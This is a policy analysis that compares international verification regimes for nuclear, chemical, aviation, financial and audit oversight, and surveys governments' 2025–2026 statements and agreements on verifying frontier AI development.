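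States accepted these safeguards in return for access to nuclear technology. The IAEA's founding statute also tasks it with spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy, according to a safeguards text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), and countries that supply reactors and fuel generally require buyers to accept inspection. Most states also wanted assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb.

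Some states insisted on a regional inspectorate as well. The European Commission has had its own nuclear inspectors since the Euratom treaty of 1957, and in the 1970s the members without nuclear weapons did not want the IAEA to replace these inspectors. Under the compromise, the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings and takes account of its work. In 1992 the two inspectorates agreed to share equipment and cut duplicated effort. Euratom is therefore a national authority on a larger scale, with the advantage that inspectors from other member states can check a German plant.

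Argentina and Brazil were rivals that had both developed enrichment technology outside international inspection. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA inspects alongside it. Each country is therefore checked by a rival with strong reason to look hard. But the two neighbours might also agree to go easy on each other, which is a good reason to keep the IAEA involved. Conflict over secrets also persisted under ABACC. In 2004 Brazil refused to let the IAEA see its centrifuges at Resende, citing commercial secrecy. Brazil and the IAEA settled on managed access, in which inspectors could check pipes and connections while panels still hid the machines.

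The main weakness of this system is that a state can account honestly for what it declares and hide the rest. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under safeguards, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 war. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives it more information and access to more places. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, calls the protocol indispensable for assurance about undeclared activities, but states can decline to sign it. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 137 had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force. The agency could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 states, it could vouch only for declared material. According to another IAEA report, the agency has also stopped drawing any conclusion about some states with little nuclear material,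 because they still use an outdated agreement that limits its inspections.

Access can also end abruptly. The IAEA (2026) reports that it stopped its inspections in Iran after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed sites by 19 November 2026, when four Western governments accused it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026) reports Iran's position that talks on monitoring can't go ahead while it faces military threats. As with Saddam Hussein's palaces, the refusal alone does not show whether the government is hiding a violation.

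Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives one reason to think that AI would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The argument assumes that frontier AI will keep needing vast numbers of the latest chips, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. The National Institute for Public Policy rejects the comparison altogether, because arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. That objection is strong against a general cap on AI but weaker against a narrow rule such as testing before release, which doesn't require counting anything.

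Two other differences seem more serious. Uranium cannot be copied, so balanced accounts are evidence that none is missing, but even a perfect inventory of a developer's models would not show whether copies exist elsewhere. The nuclear system also places the lightest obligations on the states with the most to inspect, since the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI regime with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are.

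### What AI could borrow from the IAEA

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a study for the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. It assesses how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could start. The study sets aside the question of whether AI needs its own IAEA. It discusses three of the tools in detail, with very different ratings.

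| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, company disclosures, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as incidents, test results and outside audits | Medium |
| Itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low |

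The IAEA's open-source database collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. Independent researchers could build something similar for AI without asking any government or company. Voluntary reporting depends on developers' goodwill, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation could encourage developers to report. The hardware list scores low because no international body has the power to demand one.

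These ratings measure how easy it would be to start using each tool, not how much the tool would prove. The easiest relies on public information, so it reveals the least about a developer who is hiding something. The hardest would give inspectors figures to compare with the racks in the building. Krawec does not suggest relying on any of them alone. In Krawec's account, the IAEA's strength is that it compares states' reports with inspectors' findings and open sources, so a false declaration has to match evidence that the state does not control.

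For the rule about testing before release, a public database could show that a model was released without a published test, and a hardware list would help find developers the authority had missed. Neither could show whether a test was honest. The nuclear tools also rely on a fairly stable industry. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, describes training planned for this year's IAEA symposium on applying safeguards to new reactor designs. Reactors take years to design and build, so there is time for such preparation. AI developers can release several models in that time, and Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can write rules.

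### Chemical companies and drug companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably the closest precedent for inspecting private industry. Every member must set up or designate a national authority. This authority collects declarations from companies, passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and accompanies OPCW inspectors. The inspectors visit commercial plants that make or use chemicals of concern, and compare the equipment and records with the declaration.

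A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. Under the convention's rules on managed access, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, shut down computers and let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is not hiding a violation. Without this duty, a host could use managed access to block an inspection.

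In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member asked for a challenge inspection. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. Routine inspections have gone better, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all the stockpiles that members declared. But members may not declare everything. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation later held it responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. The United States has also weakened the regime through its 1998 implementing law, which lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

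The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. States signed it in 1972 and left each member responsible for its own compliance, and the Soviet Union went on to run an enormous secret weapons programme. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to facilities and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and business secrets at risk. Daley also attributes the failure to disputes over export controls. The technology made those disputes worse, since a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

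American industry took opposite positions on the two treaties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association advised negotiators, helped to arrange trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the chemical convention. It wanted to distance its members from chemical weapons and to protect their sales. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States did not ratify. The association had also helped to shape the confidentiality rules, so its members knew what they would have to show.

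The drug industry's association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Its members feared that visits would expose their production methods and microbe strains, and that a mistaken accusation could ruin a company's reputation. They also had little to lose if the protocol failed, because U.S. absence would not have cost them as many sales as absence from the chemical weapons treaty would have cost chemical companies. The industry did not defeat the protocol alone, since the Bush administration also had military objections, but it was a powerful domestic ally for an administration that wanted to refuse. The chemical industry, by contrast, had supported the chemical weapons treaty.

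AI developers have more in common with the drug companies. A visitor who learns how a bulk chemical plant works still has to build one, but a thief can grow a stolen strain or immediately run a model from stolen weights. Developers might still behave like the chemical companies if a treaty closed foreign markets to those outside it. Even then, inspectors would have a harder job, because the chemical treaty works from lists of unchanging substances such as sarin, and no one can write an equally durable list of dangerous models.

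### Grading the regulator

In aviation and finance, international inspectors mostly examine how governments oversee companies rather than the companies themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited states' safety oversight since 1999. Each state's aviation authority licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and inspects airlines. ICAO's auditors check whether the authority has the laws, trained staff and procedures to do this, and whether it fixes the problems it finds.

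States had strong reasons to agree to a common audit of their aviation regulators by a UN agency. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognise each other's licences and certificates as long as they meet minimum standards, so every government depends on foreign regulators it can't control. The United States had also begun judging foreign regulators itself in 1992, and a UN audit was easier to accept than a judgment by the United States alone.

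ICAO cannot ground an airline, but it publishes its most serious findings, and other governments respond by restricting the country's airlines. In 2015, ICAO flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand's licensing of airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new American services. Thailand reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines. ICAO lifted the flag in 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025.

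A regulator's good audit record does not guarantee that every product it approves is safe. The American aviation authority had a strong record in ICAO's audits, and other countries relied on its approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. It had delegated much of that approval work to Boeing employees. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before the American one did, and several then made their own checks before letting it fly again. A treaty that certified national AI regulators could fail in the same way if a regulator left the testing to the developer.

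The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, assesses states using officials from other countries. These assessors study a state's laws, interview its regulators, police and banks, and judge whether the rules work in practice. They do not audit individual banks. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and a few, such as North Korea and Iran, face a call for countermeasures. The list has no legal force over banks, but they treat it as a warning. Two IMF economists, Kida and Paetzold, estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The estimate is uncertain because countries often have other troubles when they are listed.

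Governments usually respond to assessments by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) by passing the laws the assessors want. They may be slower to enforce them, so in 2013 the FATF began scoring results separately from legislation. Its pressure is also uneven. The United States received the lowest possible rating in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies, but it did not go on the grey list. A major financial centre is harder to pressure than a small economy that depends on access to other markets, and the United States and China hold a similarly central position in AI.

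These audits rest on standards that aviation and banking regulators worked out over decades. An AI auditor could check whether a national authority had staff and legal powers, but would have no comparable standard for judging whether its model evaluations were competent. Foreign governments can also block an aircraft or a bank transfer more easily than a model that anyone can download.

### American inspectors and Chinese audit firms

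Since 2002, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has been responsible for inspecting the auditors of every company listed in the United States, including foreign ones. More than 50 jurisdictions cooperated. China refused for well over a decade, treating audit files as possible state secrets and objecting to foreign officials exercising powers on its territory. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York during that time, so American investors relied on auditors the PCAOB could not inspect.

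The United States moved to penalize China's refusal to allow audit inspections only after a scandal. In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted to inventing sales, and in December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It barred trading in a company's shares if the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk of a trading ban. China dropped a rule that its own officials must lead such inspections, and in August 2022 the two sides signed an inspection agreement.

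On paper, the agreement gave the PCAOB broad access. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see complete files, keep what they needed and question any of the staff involved. According to the Chinese regulator, inspectors would receive the files through Chinese authorities, and Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Inspectors could view especially sensitive material, such as personal data, but not copy it. The agreement thus let China describe the inspections as cooperation between regulators and let the PCAOB claim full access.

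More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had received complete access for the first time, which lifted the immediate threat of delisting. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. Later that year it fined three Chinese and Hong Kong firms and several individuals a total of $7.9 million. The faults the inspectors found are better evidence of access than the agreement's wording.

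China accepted inspections that it had long called a violation of its sovereignty, but it had some ways to limit what it gave up. Two weeks before the agreement, in August 2022, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York exchange. They gave business reasons, but leaving also kept their auditors' files out of future American inspections. The threat of delisting also worked because the companies wanted access to American stock markets, which the United States could withhold by law.

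In AI it's less clear who could make such a threat. A developer that wants to sell in Europe would have reason to accept European inspectors, but one that gives its model away needs no permission to list or sell it. Model weights are also worth much more to a competitor than an old audit file, and audits follow accounting standards that change slowly. According to the Chinese regulator, the agreement gives each side the same right to inspect audit firms in the other's territory. The US government would probably find equal rights harder to accept in AI, because they would let Chinese officials inspect American developers.

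### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley uses this history to examine a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare all large training runs in advance and let monitors check them. The agreement would give warning without capping anyone's capabilities. Both sides might value that warning if neither expected a short lead to last. A government that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to join.

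Daley mainly argues that the familiar problems of verification make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents use to demand more proof. More proof requires more access, which brings back the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle because better analysis can detect more cheating but also extract more secrets from the same records. Chip-use figures might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with power data and hiring records. The state also has to consider what future systems could extract from data it hands over today.

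This account fits the test-ban talks well but the INF Treaty less well. The same hunt for loopholes hampered the INF negotiators, but they stopped once they had reduced the problem to a few things that a sensor at the gate could measure, such as the length of a missile stage. Daley proposes something similar for AI, called "filterability", in which the inspected state should be able to confirm what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore whatever else they saw. Daley admits that no one knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

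The second proposal deals with manufactured doubt. Experts would test possible ways to cheat under assumptions that both sides had agreed beforehand, and would publish their conclusions but not the methods. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI develops too quickly to allow two decades of preparation. It also leaves less time to react, since finding a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the model is too late.

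### What was in place when states agreed

In most of these cases, staying out would have lost the state something that powerful people at home cared about, and the access was narrow enough for its officials to accept. Neither condition was enough to secure an agreement. In the test-ban talks, the leaders wanted an agreement and the inspections would have applied to both sides, but the talks still failed over a few inspection visits. The table leaves out pressures that are hard to compare, such as the personal standing of Gorbachev or Kennedy.

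| Agreement | Who checked | What the state gained or avoided | What limited the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Each state, from outside | Less fallout, lower tension and pressure on China | No inspectors, because the ban left out underground tests |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Each superpower's own inspectors | Removal of the other side's missiles | Equal rights, and resident inspectors stayed outside the plant |
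| IAEA safeguards | IAEA, using state accounts | Civilian nuclear technology and assurance about neighbours | Focus on declared material unless the state accepted more |
| ABACC, 1991 | Argentina and Brazil, with the IAEA | A direct view of a rival's programme | Equal rights, and later panels over Brazil's centrifuges |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | OPCW, escorted by the national authority | Continued trade and the destruction of rivals' stockpiles | Managed access and confidentiality rules that industry helped to shape |
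| ICAO audits, 1999 | UN auditors, who examine the regulator | Foreign acceptance of the state's airlines | Airlines' own secrets mostly stayed outside the audit |
| FATF evaluations | Officials from other countries | Easier access to foreign banks and capital | No audit of individual banks |
| US–China audit agreement, 2022 | American inspectors, with Chinese officials taking part | About 200 companies kept their American listings | View-only files, and some state-owned companies left the exchange |

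## What governments have said and signed

Governments accepted inspection of their missiles, chemicals and audit files when they had something to lose by refusing. No government has yet had to make that choice about AI, so the evidence of willingness is mostly speeches, declarations and a few votes. At the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier (de Mooij, 2026, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*).

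To compare these statements, we can check whether each government accepts common standards, reports of serious incidents, outside verification and a standing international body, and in which forum it wants to pursue them. Politicians talk mostly about the international body, but a government can support one without agreeing to admit inspectors. Governments that reject such a body may still accept checks by a rival, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

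### The United States

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI (quoted in Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no other speaker in the debate took this position.

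Kratsios (2026) gave the reasons five months later in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, he argued that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and argued that talk of safety gives officials an excuse to centralise power. He urged other countries to build "sovereign" AI out of American components, and announced financing and technical volunteers to help poorer countries do it.

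The argument works much better for how people use AI than for how companies build frontier models. A government can sensibly set its own rules for chatbots in its schools and hospitals, but no local rule in Kenya or Norway binds a developer in California. Kratsios referred to "speculative risks" and did not explain how a country should protect itself from a dangerous model made elsewhere. The speech also cited nuclear power as a technology that the world abandoned for decades. Inspections probably didn't hold nuclear power back, since suppliers of reactors and fuel were willing to sell largely because their customers accepted inspections.

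The State Department has been slightly more open to international coordination. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He said the administration had not yet decided how far to go, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. This most resembles incident reporting, in which governments tell one another what has gone wrong without having to open data centres to inspection. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also endorsed cooperation among like-minded nations, but objected that international efforts tended to produce burdensome rules and give Chinese companies influence over standards.

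Trump was blunter at the General Assembly in September 2026, telling delegates that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to the Xinhua report in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day Kratsios warned the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That wording still allows dialogue, and the United States was talking to China, its main rival. Roytburg (2026) points out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the speech came days before a meeting with Xi Jinping in New York, and de Mooij describes a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents.

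On 29 September Trump also signed a "morally binding" pledge by the heads of the largest AI companies. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the companies' own boards would handle the audits, and that no public body would receive reports or could punish a breach. Görgen is a critic, but if the description is right, the pledge would be of little use to a foreign government, because no national authority could certify that a company had kept it.

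The United States used to be more willing to join international AI efforts. During Trump's first term it endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under Biden it signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, led a UN resolution on AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. CSIS treats the September 2025 speech as a sharp break with both periods. The present refusal is therefore good evidence of this administration's position but weaker evidence of what the next one will do. Given this history, other governments would also be cautious about an American acceptance, because a later president might reverse it.

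### China

Chinese officials have taken almost the opposite position on a world body. The government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In the Security Council in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for states to develop norms and standards by international consensus, and condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. China also wants every country to be represented in AI governance, so that it does not become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

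In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would help spread AI to developing countries and align national strategies, rules and technical standards while respecting differences in national policy. The proposal did not provide for inspectors, and the organization it described is closer to a development agency with a standards department than to the IAEA.

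Sovereignty is a theme of all these texts, and for Beijing it means both freedom from foreign interference and freedom to develop AI at all. The second meaning is why the 2023 initiative states that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it may matter more to a government that cannot buy the best American chips. It also affects which verification schemes China could accept, because many depend on counting and tracking advanced chips. Chinese officials would probably regard such a scheme as an extension of American export controls unless it eased them.

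China does not accept inspection on its soil in any of these texts. The 2023 initiative supports testing and assessing AI systems according to their risks, and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports sharing information about threats. Neither lets foreign officials test an unreleased Chinese model or visit a Chinese data centre, and neither specifies who would check the results of China's own tests. A foreign government could still read either document as an opening.

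China's contribution to the Security Council's September 2026 meeting on AI was similarly general. Ambassador Fu Cong called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The invited speakers named in the report were the scientist Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, had relayed a Reuters report that DeepSeek and Moonshot would also brief the Council. Their presence would have been a small sign of openness, since governments have heard much more from American developers about their safety practices. Nine days before the meeting, the Chinese authorities had issued a third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated classification of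 risks. China is evidently willing to write standards, but it is less clear whether it would let anyone else judge if Chinese companies meet them.

A government that has said nothing about inspection may still accept it. China allows OPCW inspectors into its chemical plants, and in 2022 it admitted American audit inspectors once its companies were at risk of losing their New York listings.

CSIS thinks Beijing sees the UN mainly as a place to blunt American leadership and gain influence while Washington withdraws. That is plausible, but Beijing may have other motives too. Zhang recalls that at the Security Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse". A government that fears this has good reason to want foreign developers supervised, but it might equally tighten its own controls without letting outsiders inspect them.

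### The September call

The governments that have called most clearly for verification mostly have little AI development of their own to verify. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published on 21 September 2026, grew out of messages among leaders. When Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked Canada to join, Mark Carney texted back within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) also reports that Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints.

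The call asks companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

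The text that Finland's president published lists leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc put the number of countries at 21. The Wall Street Journal's reporters describe a club of Western leaders. That description fits the call's origins better than its signatories.

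The six powers that Stanciuc names as absent are the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading models. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit France, because the Commission cannot make foreign policy promises for a member state that has not agreed to them.

The wording is vague on some points that matter for verification. The leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory. They don't say which government would do so, or what would happen if a model failed. They also want the new institution to "enable" verification, which is weaker than "conduct". That could mean an international inspectorate, or an office in Geneva that publishes testing methods and leaves the testing to each country's AI institute. Such broad wording could make it easier to get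 both Germany and Kazakhstan to sign.

### The Paris declaration and the powers in between

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris. The leaders of three of the absent powers, France, the UK and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), as did those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The Élysée published the same document as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company.

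The Paris text covers incidents in more detail than the September call. The signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing timely information about serious ones, including cases where people lose control of an AI system. They promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and benchmarks. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Standard formats and whistleblower channels may be valuable to a foreign government because both would give it evidence that does not pass through the developer's management.

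The signatories promise less on verification than the September call sought. They commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. They give no international institution a role, and promise only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism" for incidents would help. The September call would have made testing mandatory before every deployment, whereas the companies in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A developer could keep that promise and still decide that a particular model did not need outside testers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the document lacks teeth. That criticism seems right, since the signatories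 set no penalties and name no one to check whether they keep their word.

The Paris text and the September call are compatible. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both, and the Paris signatories list the September call among the foundations for their work. A state could start with national authorities and add an international body later, but nothing in the Paris text would prevent it from stopping after the first step.

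France's position is unclear. 尚 and 谭 report that its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the Security Council meeting in September and urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global governance mechanism. Three months earlier, at the G7 summit, President Macron spoke of cooperation among democracies to keep advanced AI from authoritarian regimes. He put national bodies first, and SecurityWeek quotes him as saying: "Our relevant agencies must first cooperate." These aims may conflict, because China is unlikely to open its laboratories to a system meant to deny it advanced AI. Macron also told the General Assembly that every region should be able to scrutinise the AI systems it uses, instead of relying on "a handful of private actors", and that France intended to take part in the frontier AI race. This is mainly a case for stronger French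 auditors, and Macron's remarks do not address whether foreign auditors could work in France.

The UK refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, France and India, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Publicly, then, Britain objected that the statement was too weak. Prime Minister Andy Burnham now wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's coming presidency of the G20. The G20 is an attractive forum for this because all six powers absent from the September call belong to it. But it works by consensus and has no permanent secretariat, so it could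 announce a verification system but would need another organisation to run it.

Japan has mostly worked through the G7. During its 2023 presidency it began the Hiroshima process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD now collects companies' reports on how they follow the code. By signing in Paris, Japan accepted common standards, incident reports, and independent evaluation under national oversight. None of this obliges Japan to support a new institution.

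India's position is the hardest to determine among the large states. It helped to organise the 2025 summit in Paris and signed the statement there, which called for a "global dialogue" on AI. It also hosted the next summit, in New Delhi. It was not listed on either the September or the November document when they were published. The 2025 statement focused on access to the technology, sustainability and market concentration, so India's signature provides almost no evidence about whether it would admit an evaluator.

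Russia's deputy UN ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. Under a consensus rule, any participant can block a decision. In an inspection system, that would be close to the veto over inspections that the Soviet Union demanded in the test-ban talks. Going through the Security Council would not avoid this problem, because Russia, China and the United States can each veto its resolutions.

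### A treaty that leaves oversight at home

One binding international treaty on AI exists, though its main subject is human rights. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

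The convention requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance, and to ensure that this body is independent and impartial and has the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A state that actually did this would have closed the expertise-authority gap, at least for the risks the treaty covers. Parties must also require developers, where appropriate, to test AI systems before first use and after significant changes. This is close to the example rule about testing frontier models before release, but the tests concern risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The words "where appropriate" also let each government decide when to require them.

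The international follow-up is much lighter. A party must report on its measures to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss how to interpret the treaty, make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably. It cannot send inspectors, question a regulator's staff or see a company's records. The treaty has no equivalent of ICAO's audits, so the other parties have only the government's own account of its measures.

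The exemptions would also matter for frontier models. The treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research and development mostly fall outside it until a system is ready for use. The full obligations cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply those obligations or address the risks by other suitable means. A state could therefore join in good faith and still keep its most sensitive AI work, and much of its private industry, outside the treaty's main rules.

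The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States signed under Biden but has not ratified, so the treaty does not bind it. China took no part in the negotiations, and the Council had expelled Russia in 2022. The convention is still better evidence of what its signatories will accept than a summit declaration, because government lawyers bargained over every clause knowing it would be law. The signatories agreed to strict wording about their own regulators but to almost nothing about giving other countries' regulators access.

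### Votes at the United Nations

Most UN decisions on AI are adopted without a vote, so there is no record of who disagreed. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions this way, an American-led one on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on helping developing countries build capacity. It did the same in August 2025 with the resolution that created the International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue. A resolution can pass by consensus as long as no state objects strongly enough to call for a vote, and this tends to produce texts with little controversial content.

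Spain and Costa Rica led months of negotiations over that resolution. CSIS reports that many governments from developing countries stressed their sovereignty and claimed a say in who would sit on the panel, while many Western governments wanted an independent body with members chosen on merit. The final text excludes military uses of AI. Governments creating a body to verify compliance would have to settle the same argument about its inspectors, and much more would depend on the outcome than it did for a panel that only writes reports.

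Two recorded votes give a better idea of where states stand. In September 2024 the Assembly was about to adopt the Pact for the Future, which included the promise to set up the panel and the dialogue. Russia proposed an amendment saying that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Members voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. Many of the 143 care a great deal about their sovereignty and probably voted to save a pact they had negotiated at length, so the result doesn't mean they would welcome inspectors.

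In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel cannot give orders to any government or company, so the US vote suggests that Washington objects to almost any UN role in AI. That makes American support for a UN inspectorate very unlikely under this administration. The vote has less bearing on an arrangement outside the UN in which American officials could inspect other countries.

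### How the positions compare

The table sorts these statements by the questions at the start. "Not stated" means the government's statements and signatures described above do not settle the point.

| Government | Common standards | Incident reports | Outside verification | Standing international body | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposes global ones | Open to coordination; narrow agreement with China | Not stated | Rejects | Bilateral deals and like-minded partners |
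| China | Yes, by consensus | Supports sharing information on threats; narrow agreement with the US | Not stated | Supports | UN, plus its own proposed organisation |
| Signatories of the September call | Yes | Yes | Yes in principle, form left open | Willing to explore | UN |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Independent evaluation under national authorities | Not stated | G20 |
| France | Yes | Yes | Independent evaluation under national authorities | Supports a global mechanism | UN, and cooperation among democracies |
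| Japan | Yes | Yes | Independent evaluation under national authorities | Not stated | G7 |
| India | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | International summits |
| Russia | Wants controls decided nationally | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Talks between governments, by consensus |

The United States and China disagree about almost everything in the table except incident reports. Neither has said what inspections, if any, it would accept, which is the most important question for verification. American officials have rejected a world body without saying whether they would accept reciprocal checks, while Chinese officials have supported one but haven't specified what it could look at. Their speeches therefore don't show that China would accept inspection or that the United States would refuse it.

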